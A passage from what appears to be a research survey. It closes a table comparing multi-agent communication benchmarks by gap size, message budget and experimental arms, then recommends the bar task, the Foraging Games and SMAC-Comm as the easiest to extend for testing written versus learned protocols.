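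| SMAC-Comm | Large on scouting maps | Adjustable | Yes, since 2026 | No | No learned symbols |
| SMACv2 | 3 to 8 points in win rate | Adjustable | Yes, since 2026 | No | Too little headroom |
| Football | Small unless players' views are limited | Adjustable | Yes, since 2026 | No | Too little headroom |
| Foraging Games | About 50 points | 2 bits per step | No | Yes | No hand-written or vector arm |
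| Multi-task suites | Not measured | Ten numbers | No | No | No matching silent arm |
| *Math Takes Two* | Up to the gap between guessing and 100% | At most eight characters | Not included | Not included | No vectors |
| Chauhan and Bera's bar task | 49 points | 2 bits | Yes | Only in the drone task | No structured arm or noise |

The bar task and the Foraging Games would need the fewest changes. The bar task already has a silent arm, a full-information reference and a hand-written protocol, so researchers would mainly need to add larger messages, noise and a structured arm. The Foraging Games would need more new arms, but the grid is small and a single consumer graphics card can run all the training. SMAC-Comm is the best choice for a test in a more complex game, because the written protocol beat learned vectors by a large margin on its scouting map. Adding a rounded-vector arm and a learned-symbol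 arm to SMAC-Comm would show whether the written protocol does better because of the information it carries or because the agents don't have to learn it.
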